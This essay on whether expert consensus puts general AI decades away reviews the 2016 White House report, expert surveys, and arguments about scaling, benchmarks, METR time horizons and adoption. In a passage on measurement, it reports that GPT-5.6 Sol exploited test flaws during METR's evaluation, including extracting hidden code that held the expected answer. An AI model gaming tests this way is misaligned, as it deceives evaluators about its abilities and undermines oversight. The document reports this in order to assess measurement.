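# The Expert Consensus That General AI Is Decades Away, and How Far to Trust It

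## What the claim says and what its terms mean

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a hypothetical form of AI that would match or exceed people across nearly all intellectual tasks. People disagree about when it will arrive, and some doubt that it ever will. Officials and journalists have often said that experts agree it is decades away. Such a statement is a consensus claim, because it attributes a view about the date to experts as a group. The White House made a prominent one in October 2016, when it released the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The council coordinates science and technology policy across the US federal government.

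### The 2016 White House report

The council distinguished narrow AI, which handles a specific application such as translating text or recognizing images, from general AI, which it defined as a "notional" future system whose behavior appears at least as intelligent as a person's across the full range of cognitive tasks. It saw remarkable progress in narrow AI but judged that decades of attempts to expand narrow systems into general ones had made little headway. It reported that the "current consensus of the private-sector expert community" was that general AI "will not be achieved for at least decades", and the council's Committee on Technology agreed.

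In a covering letter, John Holdren, President Obama's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the US chief technology officer, wrote that machines were "very unlikely" to show broadly applicable intelligence at or above the human level "in the next 20 years". The White House's follow-up report on jobs, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (December 2016), used the same twenty-year horizon.

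The evidence behind the sentence was thin. Its footnote gives a range of expert opinion, from 2030 to "centuries from now", and some earlier predictions about AI that proved too optimistic, but it cites no survey. The earliest date was only 14 years away, so at least some of the experts the council had in mind did not hold the view it attributed to their community. The council had also gathered opinion directly, through five public workshops and a request for comments that drew 161 responses. It reported that leading researchers saw no clear path to general AI.

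The council does cite one survey, in a later chapter on monitoring progress. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) collected answers from 170 people in 2012 and 2013. The council reported its finding that half of the respondents thought human-level general AI at least 50 percent likely by 2040, and called such predictions highly uncertain. It did not report that the median respondent gave a 10 percent chance by 2022, six years after the White House report, and a 90 percent chance by 2075.

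The council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent general AI should have "little impact on current policy". It argued that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. In its view, the government should deal with existing security, privacy and safety risks and fund research on longer-term capabilities. It also recommended that a subcommittee watch for milestones on the way to general AI and revise its list of them as expert opinion changed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, welcomed the support for long-term research and called the result "very promising" in its *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016).

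On its face, the council's argument does not depend on a date, but it does assume that there will be time to change course later. The consensus claim helps support that assumption. If general AI could arrive within a few years, a government that put off specific measures might not have time to adopt them later. Press coverage linked the date and the policy more closely. Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* (2016) followed its statement that systems with general intelligence "are decades away" directly with the line about current policy.

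### Median, agreement and confidence

"At least decades" can mean that the typical expert's median date for general AI is decades away, that most experts share this view, or that experts are sure general AI will not come sooner. These claims need different evidence, and a survey can support one while undermining another.

A forecaster's median date is the year by which they think general AI has a 50 percent chance of arriving. Surveys often report the median of these dates, which is the middle one when all respondents' dates are put in order. Neither median shows how likely any respondent thinks an early arrival is.

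A hypothetical forecaster gives general AI a 10 percent chance of arriving within 5 years and a 50 percent chance within 25. Her median date is 25 years away, so the claim about the median is true of her, but the claim about confidence is not, because she allows a 10 percent chance within 5 years. If her probability rises evenly between those dates, by 2 percentage points a year, it reaches 40 percent at 20 years. She could then sincerely say that general AI is probably decades away while putting the chance that she is wrong at 40 percent.

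Saying confidently that general AI is decades away is a much stronger claim than giving a median date decades away. If another forecaster gives only a 5 percent chance of arrival within 20 years and thinks the yearly chance stays constant, the probability that general AI has still not arrived is multiplied by 0.95 every 20 years. It reaches one half after about 13.5 such periods, so his median date is some 270 years away. Someone who expects slow progress at first and a surge later can also be confident about the next 20 years, but have a median date only 40 years away. A median date of 25 years, reported alone, does not show which kind of forecast produced it.

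The answers in the survey that the council cited resemble those of the first invented forecaster. A straight line between Müller and Bostrom's median answers, 10 percent by 2022 and 50 percent by 2040, passes through roughly 40 percent in 2036. That is hard to reconcile with "very unlikely" in the covering letter. The comparison is rough, because the line joins medians from separate answers and because the survey's definition of the machine was looser than the council's. Still, the survey supports the claim about the median but not the claim about confidence.

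A median forecast also doesn't show how much experts agree. Imagine nine experts whose median dates are 5, 6, 8, 10, 25, 70, 80, 90 and 100 years away. The middle answer is 25 years, and no other answer is within a decade of it. Real answers also vary widely. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median of the 50 percent years was 2040, but the mean was 2081 because some respondents chose very late dates.

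A dispute from the same autumn concerned the difference between expecting a late date and being confident of one. Three weeks before the White House report, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni published a poll in MIT Technology Review (2016). He had asked fellows of the main American AI society when "we will achieve Superintelligence", meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Most of the 80 who replied chose "more than 25 years", which Etzioni treated as beyond the foreseeable horizon. One of them was the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who objected to the inference. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell (2016) replied that a distant expected date is no reason to ignore a catastrophic risk, and compared the case to climate change.

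Etzioni also didn't specify how likely arrival had to be by the date a respondent gave. Someone who answered "more than 25 years" might have meant the date by which arrival was as likely as not, or the date by which it was nearly certain. Toby Walsh, in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), noted that Etzioni's results look similar to Müller and Bostrom's if the question is read as asking when arrival would be 90 percent likely. On that reading, we can learn little from the poll about the chance of an early arrival.

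### What would have to arrive

Surveys rarely use the term "general AI". Müller and Bostrom coined the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to avoid expressions that would put off some respondents or suggest a particular school of thought. They defined it as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...", and later conceded that they should perhaps have specified what "most" meant.

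AI Impacts, the research group that runs the largest surveys of AI researchers, uses the same term but defines it more strictly. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines HLMI as existing when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so a machine that did everything well at ten times a human wage would not count. AI Impacts told respondents to leave aside tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to think about feasibility rather than adoption. From here on, HLMI has this stricter meaning unless the text states otherwise.

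In the same surveys, other respondents forecast when full automation of labor (FAOL) would arrive, the point at which machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts for HLMI and FAOL that are about 70 years apart, although the two should arrive at about the same time, since occupations consist largely of tasks.

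Other definitions fall in between. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz and colleagues, 2022) asked about machines that can do "every or almost every task" that people can do now. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, compares predictions of when machines will be able to do most purely cognitive labor better, faster and more cheaply than humans. This definition leaves out physical work, as the council's did in 2016. Under either of these last two definitions, general AI could exist before any robot can wire a house. HLMI as AI Impacts defines it would then still be some way off, so a forecast date is hard to use without its definition.

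### Who the experts are, and how to check them

The council wrote of a "private-sector expert community" and did not list its members. In later debates the word "expert" covers several kinds of people:

- Academic researchers, who publish on AI methods. AI Impacts found its respondents by collecting the names of authors at six leading publication venues.
- Staff of AI laboratories, who build the largest systems and may see results before publication. They also have a commercial stake in how the public sees progress.
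- Forecasters with a track record. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, draws on "superforecasters" for its expert panel. As *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains, they earned the title through accuracy in earlier tournaments, such as an online contest on geopolitical questions.
- Economists and policy analysts, who study how quickly firms take up a technology, what it does to jobs and growth, and what laws or shortages might slow it down.

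No group has all the relevant knowledge. Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and may lack general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect progress. Superforecasters have a good record, but mostly on other subjects and over shorter periods. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute put questions about general AI to AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, so readers can compare their answers.

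Calibration, one way to check a forecaster, is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10 percent chance to each of a hundred events, about ten of them occur. Checking this takes many forecasts with known outcomes, but general AI will arrive once at most. A forecaster's calibration on this question therefore has to be inferred from other questions, which may not resemble it.

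A base rate is how often something has happened in a class of comparable past cases. If 20 of 100 earlier technologies arrived by the date experts had predicted, the base rate of success is 20 percent, and that is the starting estimate for a new prediction of the same kind. Choosing the class is the hard part. The council reasoned from past cases when it pointed to the long history of excessive optimism about AI. A critic could choose a different class, such as eminent scientists who declared something impossible. Dafoe and Russell did so with the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the prospect of atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction.

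### Three positions and a test

There are three main positions on when general AI will arrive. The first is that it is still decades away, because current methods lack abilities it requires and nobody yet knows how to supply them. The second is that it could arrive within years, because AI systems are improving quickly and already do a growing share of AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), for example, argues that full automation of that research within the next few years "should be taken seriously". The third is that nobody can predict the date precisely enough to be useful, and that policy should not rest on any single forecast.

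People can combine parts of these positions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, as Dafoe and Russell quote him, wrote in a book on superintelligence that his argument did not depend on predicting the date "with any precision". He also thought that the experts in his surveys gave too little probability to late dates. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), a summary of expert opinion published by the World Economic Forum, similarly reports that leading AI scientists strongly expected HLMI, in Müller and Bostrom's sense, this century but thought it very difficult to predict when.

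"Decades" is plural, so the shortest period that fits the 2016 sentence is twenty years, the same period that Holdren and Smith gave in their letter. Read this way, the sentence is false if general AI arrives before late 2036, and the halfway point is October 2026.

The test gives a clear date but is less clear about what would count as general AI. The fairest standard is the council's own, which requires performance at least equal to a person's across the full range of cognitive tasks and does not mention cost or physical work. Even by that standard, the outcome won't fully settle whether experts in 2016 had good grounds for confidence. If general AI arrives in 2033, the sentence will be false, but events that a careful forecaster calls very unlikely do sometimes happen. If 2036 passes without general AI, the sentence will have been true, though the experts could have been right without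 good grounds.

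## The case that general AI is decades away

Most people who think general AI is still far off accept that today's systems, which are much more capable than those of 2016, write useful software and solve some hard problems in mathematics. They argue that the systems still lack abilities that general intelligence requires, that the growth in computing power behind recent progress can't last, that test results overstate how well AI does real work, and that firms take up new technology slowly. These arguments don't depend on one another, and not all of them imply that general AI is decades away.

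### Missing abilities

Most leading AI systems build on large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text. Developers have improved them largely by scaling, which means training bigger models on more data with more computing power. Critics think no amount of scaling will produce certain abilities. Most researchers seem to share this doubt. In a 2025 poll by the main American AI society, 76 percent of respondents thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general AI.

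One missing ability is continual learning, or learning from experience after training ends. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, explained the problem to podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025). A model stores what it learned in training in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Karpathy calls this a "hazy recollection" of the internet. The text of the current conversation sits in a context window, which he compares to working memory. The next conversation starts with an empty window and the same weights. People seem to move some of each day's experience into long-term memory while they sleep, and LLMs have no equivalent.

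Patel estimated that the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 holds about 0.07 bits in its weights for each token (a word or part of a word) it read in training, compared with about 320 kilobytes for each token in its context window. The second figure is about 35 million times the first.

A longer context window lets a model use more of a conversation at once, but doesn't change what it knows afterwards. Patel asked whether continual learning might emerge if developers rewarded models for remembering across sessions. Karpathy doubted it, because each session starts from the same weights. He thinks developers need a separate process that reviews what happened and writes part of it into the weights, perhaps into a small set for each user. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, also regards the lack of durable memory as a basic limit of LLMs, according to The News International's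 *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* (2026).

Karpathy suspects that models already rely too much on what they have memorized. When he wrote nanochat, a small ChatGPT clone of about 8,000 lines, coding models kept trying to put back a standard component he had replaced. He concluded that they were weak at "code that has never been written before", which is the kind AI researchers need.

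He also criticizes reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and developers reward the successful ones. If 3 attempts in 100 reach the right answer, training reinforces every step in those three, including the mistakes. A person would review the attempt and work out which steps had helped.

LeCun's main concern is the physical world. At a summit in India, he said that public internet text comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly the visual information a child takes in during its first four years, as the Hindustan Times reported in *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* (2026). For a child awake 11 hours a day, that is about 1.7 megabytes a second. LeCun concluded that training on text alone can't produce human-level intelligence. He was still making this argument in November 2026, according to Sina's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026).

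LeCun doesn't think adding video to the same kind of model would be enough. Predicting the next item works for language because a model chooses from a fixed set of tokens. Camera and sensor data are continuous and noisy, and much of the detail is unpredictable. His company, AMI Labs, is therefore building "world models", which ignore unpredictable detail, predict the consequences of actions and use those predictions to plan. He has a commercial interest in the argument, since investors have put $1.03 billion into the company, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026).

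Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who emphasizes reliability, told the South Korean newspaper 아시아경제 in *마커스 "AGI 가능하지만 현 AI는 패턴 인식기일 뿐"* (2026) that LLMs are pattern recognizers, which make errors when a situation is too rare in their training data. On this view, more data would cover more situations but would not give a model the understanding it needs for new ones. Marcus also denies that scaling must keep working. In a lecture quoted in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026), he described scaling laws as "empirical observations, like Moore's Law". He thinks general AI will require new ideas as well as a combination of neural networks and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and concepts.

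Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, agrees with part of this diagnosis. In April 2026 he listed continual learning, memory, reasoning and consistency as unsolved problems, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Yet his forecast shortened from 5–10 years in December 2025 to 2–3 years by the autumn of 2026. He too has a commercial stake, and he has acknowledged that he uses some urgent language to make governments pay attention.

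Hassabis's position suggests the best reply to this argument, which is that we can't tell from a list of missing abilities how long it will take to develop them. When Patel asked Karpathy why he had chosen a decade rather than one year or fifty, Karpathy answered that the problems seemed difficult but tractable, and that after 15 years of watching predictions in the field, "it just feels like a decade to me".

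LeCun's comparison has weaknesses. It counts bytes, not useful information, and video is highly repetitive. People born blind reach full human intelligence without the visual data. He also gives the example that no robot can yet do what a cat can, but this concerns physical skill, which the council's definition leaves out.

### Claims that events have overtaken

Some older versions of the argument no longer hold. Critics used to cite ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy, as a test that LLMs could not pass. In October 2026, Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* repeated Chollet's 2024 criticism of LLMs and added that none had "come close to hitting the mark". By then, the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) had reported that the model scored 97.5 percent on the original test.

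AI can now do some research mathematics too. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026), Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accept that LLMs have correctly solved some open problems. OpenAI later reported an AI-generated proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Marcus and his colleagues now base their case on the claim that success on particular tasks doesn't show that a system can cope with unfamiliar ones.

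LeCun said in February 2026 that agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) "cannot exist" without predicting the consequences of their actions, which he said LLMs can't do. Agents based on LLMs already complete multi-step tasks, so the claim is too strong as stated.

A critic can reply that newer systems are no longer plain LLMs, since developers have added reinforcement learning, tools and long chains of reasoning. That may be true, but if developers keep adding to LLMs, the claim that LLMs alone are not enough is little help in predicting when the combination will be enough.

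### Slower growth in computing power

The philosopher Toby Ord makes an argument about inputs, summarized in Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026). He starts from the measured relation between computing power, or compute, and a model's prediction error, in which the error is roughly proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. Halving the error therefore requires doubling compute 20 times, an increase of about a millionfold. In an interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Ord said that developers had already halved the error once. He said the next halving would take another factor of a million, and that at the one after that it is "probably game over".

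Steady gains therefore depend on exponentially growing inputs, and these can't continue forever. Ord expects limits in each of the places where developers now spend compute:

- Pre-training, in which a model learns from a large body of text, is running short of high-quality text.
- Reinforcement learning had room for about two more tenfold increases when Ord wrote in February 2026. He estimates that a model can learn 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour this way than in pre-training.
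- Inference scaling, which lets a model compute for longer on each question, raises the cost of every use, so developers can't pay for it once and spread the expense over all their customers.

Ord accepts that developers may find a new way to turn compute into ability, as they have before. But because this isn't certain, he expects scaling to contribute about half as much to progress as it has since 2020, with "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

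Other researchers expect growth in compute to slow for practical reasons. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that investors will expand in steps and check the returns before spending more, and that larger systems will take longer to build. This could directly slow progress in capabilities. The research organization METR measures a system's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that it completes at a given success rate. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive that growth in the time horizon is proportional to growth in compute. They assume, however, that algorithmic progress depends on investment in compute, which rules out a takeoff driven by software alone.

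Even if Ord is right, the delay could be modest. Suppose scaling has supplied two thirds of progress and its contribution halves. Progress would continue at two thirds of its former speed, so an advance that would have taken six years would take nine.

Some critics of the argument think the money will keep coming. OpenAI has published figures in which its compute and revenue both roughly tripled each year, and it presents each as driving the other. Ord doubts that more compute caused the revenue. He thinks growing revenue more likely paid for the compute, and he does not expect the pattern to last.

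A stronger reply is that AI may speed up research enough to make up for slower growth in compute. METR examined the developer Anthropic from the inside in autumn 2026 and found that its progress had accelerated although its training compute was not growing faster. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026). That finding relies on Anthropic's own index of capability and on data that outsiders can't check. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also found an acceleration, but attributed much of it to higher spending, with each unit of progress costing more than the last. Ord's limits still matter if they are right, but if METR is right, AI may keep progress going as those limits approach.

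### The gap between tests and work

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks, the standard tests for AI, give a misleading picture of what it can do. He relies on figures OpenAI published in September 2026 on how often its models completed internal research tasks with and without human help. On tasks a person could do in under 15 minutes, the models succeeded without help 86 percent of the time. Naam estimates that their time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) they could complete with 80 percent success, was about 15 minutes from January to July, with no clear improvement by the end. Benchmark scores implied a horizon of about four hours for one of OpenAI's recent models.

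In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam uses newer data to put the 80 percent horizon at 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. He now finds that OpenAI's horizon grew between June and October, though far more slowly than forecasts based on benchmarks had predicted.

The choice of success rate matters because reliability falls as tasks get longer. Ord proposes a simple model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a task would take a human. Under this model, an agent that completes half of all 10-hour tasks would complete 80 percent of tasks that take about 3 hours and 13 minutes, but would reach 99 percent only on tasks under 9 minutes. A headline time horizon based on 50 percent success can therefore make a system sound much more capable than it is in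 practice.

Small failure rates also compound over long tasks. An agent that succeeds at each step 86 percent of the time and cannot correct its mistakes would complete all 20 steps of a task only about 5 percent of the time, if the steps are independent. Naam makes a similar point about fully automated research, which would require an agent to complete many tasks reliably over weeks or months. Real agents can correct some mistakes, though, and Ord accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the risk of failure falls as a task goes on.

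Part of Naam's gap comes from how people measure the tasks. METR times programmers with general skills, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster. In his November figures, the benchmark estimates are 33 times OpenAI's actual horizon and 41 times Google's. If the full tenfold difference applies, the remaining gap is only three- or fourfold. The benchmarks also favor tasks that a computer can grade, which are tidier than most research. Staff may also give harder tasks to better models, so the success rate could stay flat while the models improve.

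Naam notes that exponential growth closes large gaps quickly. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if the horizon on real tasks doubled every four months, AI would close the gap in 20 months. The growth rate therefore matters much more than the size of the gap today, but the evidence on that rate covers less than a year at one company. Naam expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, and he argues mainly against the idea of a sudden explosion. He acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

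### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue that AI is a "normal technology", whose effects will depend on how people and institutions adapt to it. A hospital or law firm has to test a new system, redesign jobs, train staff and settle who is liable for errors before it can rely on the system. Better models don't remove all of this work. Narayanan told a machine learning conference in July 2026 that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work (*What will be left for us to work on?*, AI as Normal Technology, 2026). He thinks the normal technology view holds until some discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself, and he takes that possibility seriously.

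This argument is more about the effects of general AI than its invention. A system could meet the council's definition the day a laboratory finished it, even if no firm used it for ten years. The economics writer Noah Smith wrote on his blog, Noahpinion, in September 2026 both that general AI "is certainly here" and that the world "remains much the same".

Adoption could still affect invention, because sales help pay for the next generation of models and real-world use produces experience that developers can learn from. Narayanan has also defended a "speed limit" on AI progress itself. In the Asterisk debate *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, he said that AI that transferred skills from games to open-ended tasks, or truly convincing simulations, would be strong evidence against the limit. Either could let AI learn much more without waiting for real-world experience.

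The best reply comes from Patel. In a June 2025 essay, he argued that large firms have not transformed their work with LLMs because it is hard to get "normal humanlike labor" out of the models, not because managers are set in their ways, as is usually thought. If he is right, adoption is slow largely because of the abilities LLMs lack, and an AI system that could learn a job as a new employee does might spread much faster than earlier technologies.

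### Who says "decades"

Few of these people say that general AI is decades away. Karpathy says about a decade, and he meant agents that could do the work of an employee or intern. Willison (2025) pointed out in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that others use "agent" for much less capable systems. LeCun's claim is mostly about which approach will lead to general AI. In June 2026 he said that better language models could be one path, though "kind of a slow way". A month later he was calling them a dead end, as Dina reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). He has said that human-level AI is years away, but hopes that his own approach might lead there. Ord, Naam and Narayanan argue that progress or its effects will be slower, and none of them derives a date for general AI.

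Marcus comes closest to making this case. He believes general AI is possible and expects AI to be replacing human labor on a large scale in about 20 years. But this is a forecast about jobs, and it is compatible with general AI arriving some years earlier.

*Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on compute, uses a calculation to conclude that general AI is "possibly decades" away. It projects that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, while natural text data runs out. Repeating the scaling of the roughly six years after ChatGPT's release would then take another 20 to 25 years. The conclusion holds only if training models to reason doesn't produce new abilities that are general enough, and if the models of about 2030 still fall short of crucial thresholds. Otherwise, general AI could arrive before the slowdown has had much effect.

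## The case that general AI could arrive within years

The argument for an early date begins with the measured abilities of AI systems, which have grown steadily for years and will probably keep growing. AI is also taking over some of the work of AI research, which could speed up that growth. If AI becomes good enough at this work, it could help develop whatever today's methods lack, and broad human-level ability could follow within years. The evidence is strongest for the first step and weaker for the later ones.

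### How fast measured abilities have grown

The best-known series is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and sets each task's length from the times of their successful attempts. It then runs an AI agent several times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent time horizon as the task length at which this curve crosses 50 percent. The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent works, and agents usually finish several times faster than people.

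Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's estimates for a series of leading models:

| Model | Release | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The time horizon grew 180-fold in the 35 months between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, doubling every 4.7 months on average. In May 2026, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its test tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

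*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that growth may have sped up from 2024. Later data support the faster rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a larger set of tasks and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, although in March METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated some recent values.

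METR published another update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to figures from The Information, cited by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

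The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI scores GPT-5 at 150, and its *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) scores Astra at 167, a rise of about 16 points a year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score had grown about 90 percent faster since April 2024 than before. The rate has changed little since then, so the index shows fast growth across the industry but no further acceleration in 2026.

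Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80 percent horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months, which is close to METR's figure. The match only weakly confirms that figure, because the rule comes from models that METR had measured.

Scores on two hard tests have risen even more abruptly. One of them, ARC-AGI-3, places an agent in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, all of which people can solve. The best model scored about 0.5 percent when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. In July the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* reported that the model of that name had scored 30 percent, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 99.9 percent in a setup that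 let it keep its reasoning between moves. The standard setup discards that reasoning after every move so that models from different companies can be compared fairly.

On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, the best score was about 5 percent in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Fourteen months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98 percent. Epoch AI had corrected faulty problems in the meantime, so the two scores are not for exactly the same problems, but corrections can't explain most of a rise that large.

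ARC-AGI-3 matters more for general AI because it tests how well a system learns something new. But the ARC Prize Foundation does not regard Astra's result as proof of general AI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the test's environments are closed and follow fixed rules, while the real world is more open-ended.

### Extrapolating to a working year

A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 125 times Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon, or about seven doublings. Counting from April 2026, when Anthropic announced the model, the horizon would reach a working year in about August 2028 if it doubled every four months, and in about May 2030 if it doubled every seven.

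The starting point depends on the measure. Naam reads METR's chart as showing a four-hour horizon for Mythos Preview at 80 percent success, but his figure for OpenAI's real research tasks is 16 minutes.

| Starting horizon | Doublings to 2,000 hours | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (GPT-6 Astra, as reported) | 5.6 | 23 months | 40 months |
| 16 hours (Mythos Preview, 50 percent success) | 7.0 | 28 months | 49 months |
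| 4 hours (Mythos Preview, 80 percent success) | 9.0 | 36 months | 63 months |
| 16 minutes (OpenAI's real tasks, 80 percent success) | 12.9 | 51 months | 90 months |

Even the last row ends before October 2036, when the period in the 2016 White House claim would end on its shortest reading. If the horizon started at Naam's figure for October 2026 and doubled at least every nine months or so, it would reach a working year by October 2036. Nobody has yet shown that horizons on real work grow that fast.

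The trend also may not continue. METR found that an exponential curve fit its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejects a logistic curve, which rises and then levels off, because it has seen no slowing. But METR points out that the early part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so a good fit so far doesn't rule out an imminent slowdown. One forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, charts a return to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026 as one possible path, though the figures reported in November do not show such a return.

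Long tasks are scarce, so the latest estimates are noisy. Lee notes that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, which left METR little evidence for an upper limit. The ends of that range are nearly four doublings apart, or about 15 months of progress at the faster rate.

Cheating adds to the uncertainty. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it caught the model exploiting flaws in the test more often than any other public model run on the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted these runs, according to *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026).

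Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, also objects to the 50 percent bar and notes that nobody has data at 95 or 99 percent. The table suggests that a stricter bar would delay the date less than it might seem. Moving from 50 to 80 percent adds about eight months at the faster rate, if both horizons grow equally fast. METR finds that they do and expects the same at higher levels, but it would need many more short tasks to confirm this.

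A more serious problem is that METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks involve no other agents, rarely require a model to conserve a limited resource, and seldom punish mistakes. He also criticizes METR for timing a small and unrepresentative group of people. METR says its figures describe what a new hire or outside contractor could do, and that scores drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks.

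The horizon can therefore vary widely with the kind of task. For software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted a 50 percent horizon of years to decades by the end of 2026, but a 90 percent horizon of only hours or days. A model could pass the working-year mark on such tasks and still be far from general AI.

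Requiring AI to complete tasks that take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours, may also set the bar too high. METR counts work as a single task only if it can't be split into independent pieces, so a thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task. By that definition, few jobs consist of a single 2,000-hour task. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI progress, now gives less weight to time horizons, partly because it doesn't know which horizon would be enough to automate coding, or whether any finite horizon would be.

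### AI that speeds up AI research

The evidence that AI already speeds up AI research ranges from controlled experiments to companies' own estimates.

In METR's early 2025 experiment, open-source software developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they used AI. In a later study, METR (2026) found that some of the same developers took about 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits about 4 percent less. Neither of these later results rules out a zero effect. METR suspects that the real gain is larger, because the study tended to lose the developers and tasks that AI would have helped most.

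The figures from inside AI companies are far higher. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa, a researcher at METR, calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents must have at least doubled researchers' output (Kwa 2026). Some of his colleagues disagree, and only Claude, Anthropic's own model, checked his mathematics.

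In September 2026 Anthropic also published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

METR's investigation of Anthropic remains the best outside evidence. Over 11 weeks, METR examined internal data and interviewed about 15 key staff. It found that Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR would not be surprised by a true figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the findings at length.

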